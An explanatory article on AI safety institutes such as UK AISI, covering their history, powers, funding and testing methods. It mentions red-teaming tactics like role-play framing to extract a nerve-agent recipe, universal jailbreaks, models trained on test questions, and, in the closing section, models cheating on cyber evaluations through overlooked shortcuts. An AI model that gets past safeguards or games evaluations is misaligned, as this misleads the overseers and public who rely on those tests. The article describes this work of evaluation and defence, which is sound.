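# AI safety institutes and testing clearinghouses

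## What a safety institute is and which bodies count as one

An AI safety institute is a public or publicly backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them. It usually has no power to give companies orders. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and at least eight other jurisdictions have since set up similar bodies. A testing clearinghouse is an intermediary that collects tests, testers or findings from many parties, checks or sorts them, and passes them to those who need them. The clearest difference from an institute is that a clearinghouse need not run any tests itself.

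Safety institutes have to be identified by what they do and what the law lets them do, because their names are a poor guide. The British one has been called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) since February 2025. The American one is on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The European Union has an office, and Singapore has a "trust centre" inside a university.

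### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in the spring of 2023 but has long since stopped being one. The AI Security Institute has measured how quickly this happens in one field, computer hacking. It found that two recent models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. A body that tests frontier models therefore has to keep testing new ones.

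An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, a tester might give a model a program with a known security hole, ask it fifty times to find the hole, and count the successes. A benchmark is a type of evaluation that uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule so that different models' results can be compared. One example would be three hundred multiple-choice questions on virology, scored by the share of right answers.

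Safeguards are measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as a filter that blocks questions about making nerve agents. In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get past these safeguards. If a chatbot refuses to give a nerve agent recipe, a red teamer might say she is writing a novel about a chemist and see whether it then provides the recipe.

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a model before its public release. For example, a developer might give UK AISI access to a new model some weeks before launch. UK AISI is best known for this work, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes it simply as the body that tests the most powerful models before their release.

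### From Bletchley to Seoul

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the safety institute model to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute two months later. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), with a foreword in which the minister called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity".

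The UK launched its institute in early November 2023, the same week as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own at the same time and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. Japan followed in February 2024. The year before, it had taken a lead in international AI governance by starting the Hiroshima Process during its G7 presidency.

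At the Seoul summit in May 2024, government leaders agreed to link their institutes in an international network. That month, Singapore designated its Digital Trust Centre, a research centre opened in 2022, as its safety institute. South Korea and Canada launched institutes in November 2024, India and France announced theirs within two days of each other in January 2025, and Australia announced one in November 2025. Several of the later institutes are existing research centres, or groups of them, with a new designation, perhaps partly because a government that joins the network needs an organisation to send to its meetings.

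### The first-wave definition

Araujo and colleagues described what the British, American and Japanese institutes, which they called the first wave, had in common, but did not try to define every body of this kind. All three are technical government institutions, whose staff test and study AI systems, while an ordinary policy unit would mainly advise on them. Each has a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, but none has general responsibility for AI in its country or any regulatory powers.

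"Safety" here takes its meaning from the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley. It covers deliberate misuse of the most capable models and loss of control over them, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. A hiring program that treats women unfairly would fall to another agency. Araujo and colleagues justify this division of labour on practical grounds. They argue that existing agencies can deal with AI in their own sectors, but the most advanced models change so fast that a government needs people who work on nothing else to keep up. They also report critics' complaint that so narrow a focus leaves out fairness and bias, as well as national competitiveness.

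Evaluations sit at the centre of the institutes' work, and around them Araujo and colleagues distinguish three functions:

- Research, which is mostly empirical work on how to test models and make them safer, along with efforts to build up the field, since few people yet know how to do this.
- Standards, meaning guidelines and protocols that influence how companies and governments behave. In Japan and the United States this was light work on voluntary procedures; in the European Union it feeds into binding rules.
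- Cooperation, in which the institute acts as a bridge between government, industry and other countries. It can do this because it has technical knowledge and the backing of a state.

The British institute still fits this description two years later. It will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 10 Downing Street release on Prime Minister Andy Burnham's appearance before a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to AI companies for independent evaluation of their models, and to other countries.

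The functions, though, do little to distinguish a safety institute from other bodies. Universities do research, NIST was writing standards long before chatbots became a concern, and foreign ministries routinely cooperate with other governments. The characteristics almost entirely determine which bodies count. The absence of regulatory power is an odd characteristic to include because it reflects a choice that three governments had made by 2024, and a parliament could reverse that choice without changing how the staff run their tests.

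In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to extend UK AISI's advisory role to "binding regulatory functions" (the question is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, described the institute as committed to scientific research into the most serious emerging risks. If ministers had taken up the suggestion, UK AISI would no longer have fit Araujo and colleagues' description of the first wave, but most people would still have called it a safety institute. Araujo and colleagues present their account as a simplified snapshot. For a definition that also has to cover the later bodies, "usually without regulatory power" is better wording.

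### What different bodies may demand, decide and publish

The differences between a safety institute and its neighbours are easiest to see in their rights.

A safety institute of the British type cannot compel developers to give it anything, so it works with what they agree to provide. DSIT reported in its 2025–26 annual report that UK AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers. The institute does not decide whether a model goes on sale, but it can publish research and advise ministers. Before Burnham's committee appearance, the institute wrote to him that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter was public because the prime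 minister had asked the institute to publish it.

People outside the field tend to assume that safety institutes have more power than this. In a House of Commons exchange in May 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Her criticism is fair to the voluntary approach but less fair to the institute, which has no power to hold a model back.

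A regulator can demand documents, decide that a company has broken a rule, and penalise it. It normally has to give reasons, so its decisions leave a public record. A standards body has none of these powers. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, only settles the wording of a specification through a formal procedure among its members and publishes it. The text binds a company only when a law or a contract refers to it. The American institute is somewhat harder to distinguish from a standards body because it is part of a standards agency, and Araujo and colleagues mention overlap with existing standards bodies among the criticisms of the institute model.

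A company's own safety team sees far more than any outsider, including unfinished models and their training records. But it answers to management, which decides whether a warning delays a launch and how much of the warning to make public. A private auditor works under a contract with the company it examines. The contract determines what the auditor may see, and the findings usually go to the company, which can keep them private.

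UK AISI resembles an ordinary research institute more than a regulator, but its research is meant for governments. In July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark was asked how its remit differed from that of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. She answered that UK AISI was there to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

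Governments have tended to give other tasks, such as investigating incidents and writing rules, to other bodies. The British Budget of October 2026 provided £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). On 15 July 2026, eight months after announcing its institute, Australia set up a separate office to design and legislate a national AI standard, with mandatory requirements for large data centres, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*.

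### Cases that strain the definition

The European Union's AI Office is hard to classify because it has regulatory power, which an institute is not supposed to have. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and can fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Its mandate is also much broader than that of the first-wave institutes. Still, Araujo and colleagues found that it does an institute's work in several respects. It has a unit for AI safety, treats evaluations of general-purpose models as a core activity, holds technical talks with the American institute, and represents the EU where the institutes meet. It seems best described as a safety institute inside a regulator, so it belongs with the other institutes for questions about testing but not for questions about power.

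China is a borderline case because its candidates are not clearly governmental and are arguably not bodies at all. In 2024 several Chinese organisations launched a Chinese AI Safety Network. Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it and no website in Chinese. They could not tell whether the network had produced the projects on its English website or its members would have done them anyway. On that evidence the network was a label for existing work, and they left China out of their list of seven jurisdictions with institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared at the Paris summit of February 2025, is also made up of existing institutions.

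Singapore's institute is part of Nanyang Technological University, so it is public mainly in the sense that the state funds it and has designated it. It began with a wider remit covering trust in digital technology, and in 2024 Araujo and colleagues had too little information to say whether the new designation had changed its work. Canada's institute is hosted by a ministry, so it is governmental, but part of its research runs through a partner, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. It therefore fits less well the picture of an institute as a team of civil servants who test models themselves. India's institute is further from that picture because it has a "hub-and-spoke" design, in which universities and other partners carry out the projects.

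India's institute is also a hard case for the requirement of a safety focus. The government wants it to promote domestic research based on Indian data and suited to the country's languages and social conditions. Araujo and colleagues had suggested that a second wave of institutes, perhaps starting with France, might promote innovation and the benefits of AI as well as safety, and that developing countries might find this version more attractive. They did not foresee that the American institute would shift the same way, as it has since its first change of name in June 2025.

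METR, a non-profit organisation in California, meets every condition except government backing. Its staff evaluate frontier models for dangerous abilities, especially the ability to carry out long tasks without human help, and it has no power over anyone. State backing mostly affects who listens to an institute and who shares secrets with it. A non-profit could have reached the conclusions in UK AISI's letter of November 2026, but a prime minister would have been less likely to read them to a committee of Parliament as the reason for his policy.

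### The main institutes compared

UK AISI, the best documented institute, is probably now part of the Cabinet Office, although sources disagree. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026, and under *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, responsibility for the institute passes to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's notice of a senior appointment in September, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), is consistent with this. The institute's website is out of date and still describes it as part of the old department. So does the web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, published on 30 November. Some reference works instead place the institute in the new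 Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That office contains a new AI Taskforce and core Cabinet Office functions, but the fact sheet does not list the institute among its parts.

The table gives the latest available figures, some of which are several years old or were only planned figures when governments announced them. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Jurisdiction and body | Start | Host | Budget | Staff | Power over companies |
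|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Cabinet Office | About £66 million a year (press figure), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | None |
| US: CAISSI | November 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce | About $10 million a year | About a dozen (2024) | None |
| EU: AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | €46.5 million to set up | – | Can request information, evaluate models and impose fines |
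| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | – | About 23 | None |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 10–20 billion won a year (plan) | At least 30 (plan) | None announced |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | June 2022; institute since May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year | – | None announced |
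| Canada: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years | – | None announced |
| France: INESIA | January 2025 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the enterprise directorate | – | – | None announced |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 (announced) | IndiaAI Mission, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Up to 20 crore (200 million) rupees at first (proposal) | – | None announced |
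| Australia: AI Safety Institute | November 2025 (announced) | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million over four years | – | None announced |
| China: Chinese AI Safety Network | 2024 | No single host | – | – | None announced |

The annual figure in circulation for the British institute's budget is unofficial. *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column in Mint, gave £240 million from the government in 2025 and about £66 million a year. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that CAISSI gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget. This implies a British budget of about $80 million, close enough to £66 million that the two reports support each other.

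HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes the extra £120 million, and the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in the Budget. The Treasury did not give a period for this money, although in the same release it spread £23 million for another body, the AI Economics Institute, over three years. The extra £120 million would raise UK AISI's annual budget by about 60 per cent if spread over three years, and nearly triple it if spent in one.

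Britain is the outlier in funding. Averaged over the years it covers, Canada's money comes to C$10 million a year and Australia's to about A$7.5 million. These sums, like the Singaporean, American and planned South Korean ones, are between 5 and 15 million US dollars a year at recent exchange rates. The American body, CAISI, has roughly the same $10 million that its predecessor had in 2024, even though most of the leading developers are based in the United States. Staff figures are too incomplete for much of a comparison, but those available also show Britain ahead. UK AISI's technical staff alone outnumber the American, Japanese and planned South Korean staff combined.

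## The case for a separate public testing body

Governments could have left the testing of AI models to the companies that make them, or given the job to an existing agency. The argument for a new, specialised institute rests on five premises:

1. Developers know more about their models than governments do.
2. A developer's report on its own product is weak evidence.
3. Nobody can judge some of the risks without classified knowledge.
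4. Testing methods are a public good, and the market supplies too little of them.
5. A technical body without regulatory power can hire faster and win more cooperation than a regulator can.

The conclusion is that a government should set up a public institute that tests advanced models and leaves regulation to others. The knowledge gap and the weakness of self-reporting support testing by an outsider, but that outsider could be a private firm. The need for classified knowledge is a reason to use a government body, the public-good premise is a reason to fund it with public money, and the last premise is a reason to keep it separate from the regulator.

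### The knowledge gap

*The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) reports that before the Bletchley summit, companies normally only briefed officials on the risks of their models. The British institute's founding paper, by DSIT, described "large insight gaps" between industry, governments, academics and the public, and said that competition law and concerns about intellectual property limit what companies can tell one another. A public tester with access to several developers' models may therefore learn things that no single developer knows.

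A law requiring developers to give their test results to a few government experts might cost less than a public testing body, but it would reveal only what developers had already found. It would still help, especially with facts that outside tests can't easily uncover, such as what data went into a model. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed them all before release. It presumably did not know about them before UK AISI's tests, so a disclosure law would not have revealed them.

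### Companies as judges of their own models

Developers have good reasons to test carefully, since a model that helped someone build a weapon would be a disaster for the company too, but they also have reasons to stop testing when the launch date arrives. The Society for Computers & Law reported in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* that former employees told the committee about commercial pressures, and about contracts and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns. The developers assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety thresholds, and each decides for itself whether its models meet them.

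Even an honest report is hard to use. DSIT noted in 2023 that outsiders could not verify the results of tests inside companies. *AI Safety Institutes* (2024), by Alexandre Variengien and Charles Martinet, found no standard approach to the quality and consistency of such tests. A developer can also choose tests that suit its model, or train the model on the test questions. *Under the radar?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, likened training on the questions to seeing an exam paper in advance.

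Redundancy can provide an extra line of defence, as Araujo and colleagues point out in discussing overlap between public bodies. This answers critics who object that a public tester duplicates work that companies do with more staff and better access, but only if the public tester finds things the companies missed. UK AISI apparently does. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). An institute that merely repeated a developer's own question sets would be much harder to justify.

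### Classified knowledge and national tests

A tester has to know how dangerous pathogens are made to judge whether a model's instructions for making one would work. States keep much of that knowledge secret. DSIT concluded that only governments can run national security evaluations, and UK AISI draws some of its staff from British intelligence agencies. The United States has run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026, according to CEPA.

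This premise covers only part of an institute's work. METR specialises in testing whether models can replicate on their own, and the London company Apollo Research specialises in testing whether they deceive people. Neither subject seems to require state secrets. Secrecy also makes official results hard to check, as it does with company results. UK AISI cannot publish all its findings, so the public has to take its word for some of them. Still, the institute has no model to sell and MPs can question the ministers responsible for it, so its claims should be more credible than a developer's.

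Another difficulty is that each government guards its own secrets and may therefore want its own tester. Companies could then face what Granados Hernández calls a patchwork of overlapping evaluation regimes. She wrote as a Google Public Policy Fellow, and the patchwork would affect Google, but people outside the industry share the concern. Araujo and colleagues expect diminishing returns as more institutes run the same general tests. They suggest that institutes specialise. Japan and the Netherlands, which matter in the supply of computer chips, could work on governing computing power, while Britain and Canada could concentrate on research.

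A patchwork of voluntary tests mostly takes up developers' staff time. It becomes a serious obstacle when governments write different tests into law, which an institute without regulatory power cannot do. The patchwork objection is therefore a good reason for many countries to borrow other institutes' tests, as Japan planned to do in 2024, but it does not justify having no government run tests.

### Testing methods as a public good

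A published testing method is what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for others and the producer cannot easily exclude people who do not pay. A company that spends a year working out how to measure a model's hacking ability cannot charge rivals who read about its method, so companies will tend to spend less on such methods than they are worth to everyone combined.

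The available evidence fits this reasoning but does not prove it. *Under the radar?*, which drew on 16 expert interviews and a literature review, found that existing evaluations seemed to serve corporate needs or academic curiosity. Nobody had much incentive to develop the tests that regulators or the public would want. UK AISI has filled part of the gap with Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that several other national institutes and independent testers use it. They think that, with continued government support, Inspect could make it much cheaper to start new testing firms. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that free software also survives changes to the institution that wrote it.

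Testing firms can do well without anyone paying for new methods, because they mainly sell testing as a service. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the testing and assurance firms and research groups around UK AISI with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year for the British economy, but these figures are weak evidence that the market is paying for new methods without the state.

A harder objection to answer is that the state could fund this public good by giving money to universities. *Under the radar?* recommends funding for basic research on evaluation. But researchers have to try out their methods on real models, and the same report found that evaluators without existing ties to a company get limited access. A national institute is more likely to get access.

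Some test material also has to stay secret, because developers could train their models on it. The industry association techUK (2024) reported that UK AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential for this reason. A secret set of questions is not a public good in the economist's sense, because its owner can charge for its use. The public-good argument therefore supports public spending on software and basic methods more strongly than it supports a public stock of test questions.

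### Speed and cooperation without power

Araujo and colleagues argue that the first institutes benefited from being small, full of experts and free of complicated procedures. An agency that can fine companies has to give them a hearing first, and it attracts more political attention. The institutes hired well. The American one recruited Paul Christiano, who pioneered training models with human feedback, and the British one recruited Geoffrey Irving, a leading safety researcher. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say UK AISI still attracts top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector.

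None of this shows that the British institute succeeded because it lacked regulatory power. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, told CEPA that it succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent. A regulator could have most of these. Cooperation may even depend on the possibility of regulation. Araujo and colleagues think companies give access partly because they expect stronger enforcement if they refuse.

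ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn UK AISI into an independent regulator. Araujo and colleagues see some merit in combining expertise and regulatory power in one body, because the resulting rules might be more technically sound. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called UK AISI's work invaluable but noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It recommended a separate regulator that could delay or prohibit deployment, with UK AISI supplying the technical evidence.

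The committee's plan would keep the testers out of enforcement, although developers may become more guarded once a finding can block a launch. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* explains that some people would wait to create such a regulator because safety standards and the scientific understanding of the risks are still immature. The case for a tester without a regulator is strongest while both are immature, and will probably weaken as the science improves.

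### Testing a model and testing a product

Even if all five premises are true, an institute is of little use unless tests on models are some guide to safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (May 2024) argued that such tests are not enough to show whether models, or the products built on them, are safe in real conditions. Its researchers spoke to dozens of people working on AI evaluation and to safety experts in fields such as pharmaceuticals.

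Apart from the technical weaknesses of the tests, the researchers gave two reasons. First, small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably and override its safety features. An institute might test one version while billions of people use another, which the researchers called a "bait-and-switch". The second and more basic reason is that safety depends on the setting. If a model answers 95 out of 100 medical questions correctly in a laboratory, the safety of a symptom-checking app built on it still depends on who uses the app, how it presents the answers, and whether a frightened patient would notice a wrong one. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that UK AISI should work with sector regulators to test particular products, and that both needed legal powers to block unsafe releases.

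This criticism is right about harms that arise from ordinary use, such as bad advice or too much trust in a chatbot. It applies less to the severe risks that safety institutes concentrate on, because a hacker can often use the model directly instead of through an app. If testers get a model to break into a simulated company network, that is concerning whatever products the developer plans to sell.

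A test that finds no dangerous abilities is much less informative than one that does. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that an evaluation gives a lower bound on a model's abilities, and nobody can be certain how much more the model can do. To rule out misuse, the testers would have to be better than every potential attacker at finding ways to exploit the model. Because testing can find dangers but cannot certify safety, an institute has good reason to present itself as an early warning system.

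UK AISI does not present its tests as proof that a system is safe. DSIT's founding paper ruled out designating any system as safe, and after its first year the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote that its tests were not "government safety certificates". The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also cautioned that the institute's results came from controlled tests and were not an assessment of real-world risks.

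These disclaimers are honest but only partly address the worry about false reassurance. A customer who hears that a government body tested a model before release may well assume that it passed. Anneliese Dodds's complaint in Parliament about Grok suggests that even some politicians expect more protection than the tests can give. Araujo and colleagues report a related concern that voluntary cooperation between institutes and companies may weaken support for effective regulation.

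### Crash tests and medicines

Car crash tests and drug approval show what AI testing lacks. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration gives cars star ratings for safety. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* reports that a panellist cited these ratings as a model of how third-party standards can improve safety. A crash tester can buy a car from a dealer and put it through the same crash test as competing cars. With medicines, the company collects most of the evidence, including clinical trial results, but the regulator sets the standards and can refuse approval. This shows that testing by the manufacturer can be credible if someone else decides what counts as a pass.

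Both comparisons fail at the same point. A carmaker knows what its car can do, and a drug company applies for approval of a particular drug for a particular use, even if the drug can have unexpected side effects. But the developer of a frontier model cannot list everything the model can do, and users may discover further abilities by giving it new tools. Crash testers and medicines agencies can also use theory to judge how far a result applies beyond the test. *Under the radar?* found that such theory is lacking for AI. A car designed to do well in a crash test will at least protect people in similar crashes, whereas a model trained on the test questions may only have memorised the answers.

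### The alternatives

On balance, the five premises support an institute for the fairly narrow job of testing the most capable models for severe misuse and loss of control. For other jobs, at least one of the alternatives is better.

Companies are better placed to test during development, when they can fix a fault the same day. Some people would build on this through self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading developers as a positive step in many ways, but thought it left questions open. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) discusses a body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms police themselves under government supervision.

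Companies that test their own models may have interests that differ from the public's. Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*. His proposal partly serves his own interest, since a law would also bind Anthropic's less careful rivals, but it makes purely voluntary self-testing harder to defend.

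Private auditors can specialise, and there can be many of them, whereas even an institute of UK AISI's size could never examine every hiring tool and medical app. The auditors' weakness is that the company they examine usually pays them. California has recently passed laws to create a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, and a framework for organisations that verify the safety of models. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom also recommended compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). How well such testing works would still depend heavily on who assigns the auditors. Auditors and institutes can also work together. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI could help set the requirements for British testing firms and the national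 accreditation service could certify those that meet them.

Sector regulators know how people use a product, and many can order a company to withdraw it. A medicines regulator is much better equipped than UK AISI to judge whether doctors will rely too heavily on a diagnostic tool. But a model that can help with both hacking and biological weapons does not belong to any one sector. If every regulator had to build its own frontier testing team, they would all compete for the same few experts. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and that AI could push the figure higher.

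An international body would have more legitimacy than a club of rich countries and would give a voice to countries that cannot afford an institute. A single set of tests could also replace many national ones. China has pushed for cooperation mainly through the United Nations. But multilateral organisations are often slow, and governments would be reluctant to share weapons secrets with one. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, proposes instead that national institutes contribute their expertise to international standards through several groups of countries, at least one of which would include China. Araujo and colleagues favour a similar approach but warn that it could slow the institutes down.

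## How an institute tests a model

Testing a model involves many choices, and almost any of them can make the model look weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model would help criminals break into a hospital's computers. Its staff have to work out how such an attack would happen, agree with the developer on which version of the model to test, design tasks, and decide how much effort to put into getting the model to perform well. Then they run the tasks, grade the results, compare them with a baseline and write a report. UK AISI described its approach to most of these steps in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024).

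### Choosing a risk and a version of the model

UK AISI starts by describing how a harm would come about, which it calls risk modelling. A cyberattack on a hospital, for example, has several stages, and each needs its own tests because the institute has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking. A team that tested only one stage could miss an ability that matters at another and so underestimate the risk. It would overestimate the risk if the model passed every test but a real attacker also needed something the tests left out, such as money or an accomplice.

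Testers also have to decide what kind of attacker they are worried about. If it is beginners, they should word their prompts as beginners would, for example by taking them from recorded conversations, because prompts written by an expert would probably get better answers than a beginner could. UK AISI also wants to settle in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold, since people can easily change the threshold once they have seen a score.

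The institute then needs the developer's agreement on what to test. UK AISI asks for the version that the public will use and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also asks to be able to switch the separate safety filters on and off, and to train the model further. If the safeguards stay on, a refusal can look like inability in the scores, so the testers will underestimate what the model can do. Testing with the safeguards off overestimates what an ordinary customer could get from the model, but better indicates what could happen if the safeguards failed.

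An institute may receive the final version of a model only shortly before release, so UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model. These tests could overstate or understate the final model's abilities, because later training can remove abilities or add them. How similar the two versions had to be was still an open question in 2024.

### Four kinds of test

The cheapest kind of test is a question set. Testers ask the model hundreds of questions, and a computer grades the answers. This covers many topics quickly and shows whether the model can explain a procedure or find the mistake in one, but not whether anyone could use the answers. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade, but testers learn more about what the model can do from open questions. UK AISI advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

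In an agent task, the testers connect the model to tools and let it work through many steps by itself. UK AISI often uses "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to find a piece of data hidden in a computer system. Larger tasks take place on a cyber range, a simulated network. Success shows that the model can carry out a chain of actions without human help, but it is less certain that the model could do the same against a real organisation with security staff watching.

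Uplift studies measure what people can do with a model. One group gets the model while another gets only existing tools, such as internet search, and the researchers compare how well the two groups do. These studies are slow and expensive, so no institute can run one for every risk. The tasks also have to be harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, and the results may not apply to people with more skill or patience than the participants. So UK AISI uses uplift studies to learn what level of ability is worrying, then tracks that ability with cheaper tests.

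A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get harmful help from a model whose protections are on. UK AISI still gets past the safeguards of every system it tests. In December 2025, however, UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* reported that the time the institute's staff needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. If testers find no way past the safeguards, that only shows that the safeguards held against one team for a limited time. The test also doesn't measure how useful the model's help would be to a criminal.

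Experts can also explore a model freely, with or without its safeguards. They may follow a fixed scenario or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. This can reveal abilities that nobody wrote a test for, but the experts usually try each scenario only once.

Because time before a release is short, UK AISI planned in 2024 to begin with automated tests that take a few days. Worrying results would lead to one or two weeks of closer manual testing and then, if necessary, several weeks of expert testing and perhaps an uplift study. The plan's weakness is that if the automated tests miss an ability, the more careful ones may never take place. The institute listed this as an open problem.

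### Effort and computing budget

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. Testers can reword prompts, adjust the model's settings, train it on similar problems, or build software around it that lets it use files and check its own work. If they do too little of this, they will underestimate what the model can do. In its report on a joint exercise with other institutes, UK AISI noted an earlier finding that small changes in method can greatly affect results.

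Elicitation can also make the result too high. If testers improve their prompts on the same tasks they later score, the prompts may work only on those tasks. UK AISI avoids this by using one set of tasks to develop prompts and another to test the model.

The computing budget, which sets how long the model may work before the testers stop it, can matter just as much. Testers usually measure it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In March 2026, UK AISI and the testing firm Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) examined the effect across several fields. On the institute's own set of short hacking tasks, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks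 took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent.

A small token budget understates a model's ability most on long tasks. UK AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. With 2.5 million tokens, it estimated that the best models could succeed at least 80 per cent of the time on hacking tasks that would take a person up to roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the limit rose to 14 hours. Progress also looked faster at the larger budget, with a trend about 60 per cent steeper for models released over the previous year.

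More computing does not always improve a model's score. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because a model can check whether a program runs much more easily than whether its medical advice is good. METR (2026) suggests that the score alone is enough if extra spending barely changes it, but that testers need a measure that accounts for spending if the score is still rising. Testing with a very large budget could still overstate the present danger if no likely attacker could afford it, although this becomes less of a concern as tokens get cheaper.

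### Trials, grades and baselines

A model given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once, so testers repeat each task. They then choose whether to report the share of attempts that succeed or the chance that at least one does. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The 64 per cent figure is the better guide when a hacker can keep trying unnoticed, but it greatly overstates the chance of success when the first mistake will set off an alarm.

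Grading is simple in a capture-the-flag task, because the model either finds the hidden data or does not. Open-ended answers need a human expert to grade them or, more often, another language model with a list of what a good answer contains. The grading model may reject a correct answer that is not on the list, or accept a fluent answer that leaves out a vital step. UK AISI adjusts its automatic graders by comparing their marks with those of human experts.

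A correct final answer can still be misleading. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. If a model gets the flag through a shortcut the testers overlooked, its score overstates the skill they meant to test, even if the shortcut is some evidence of resourcefulness.

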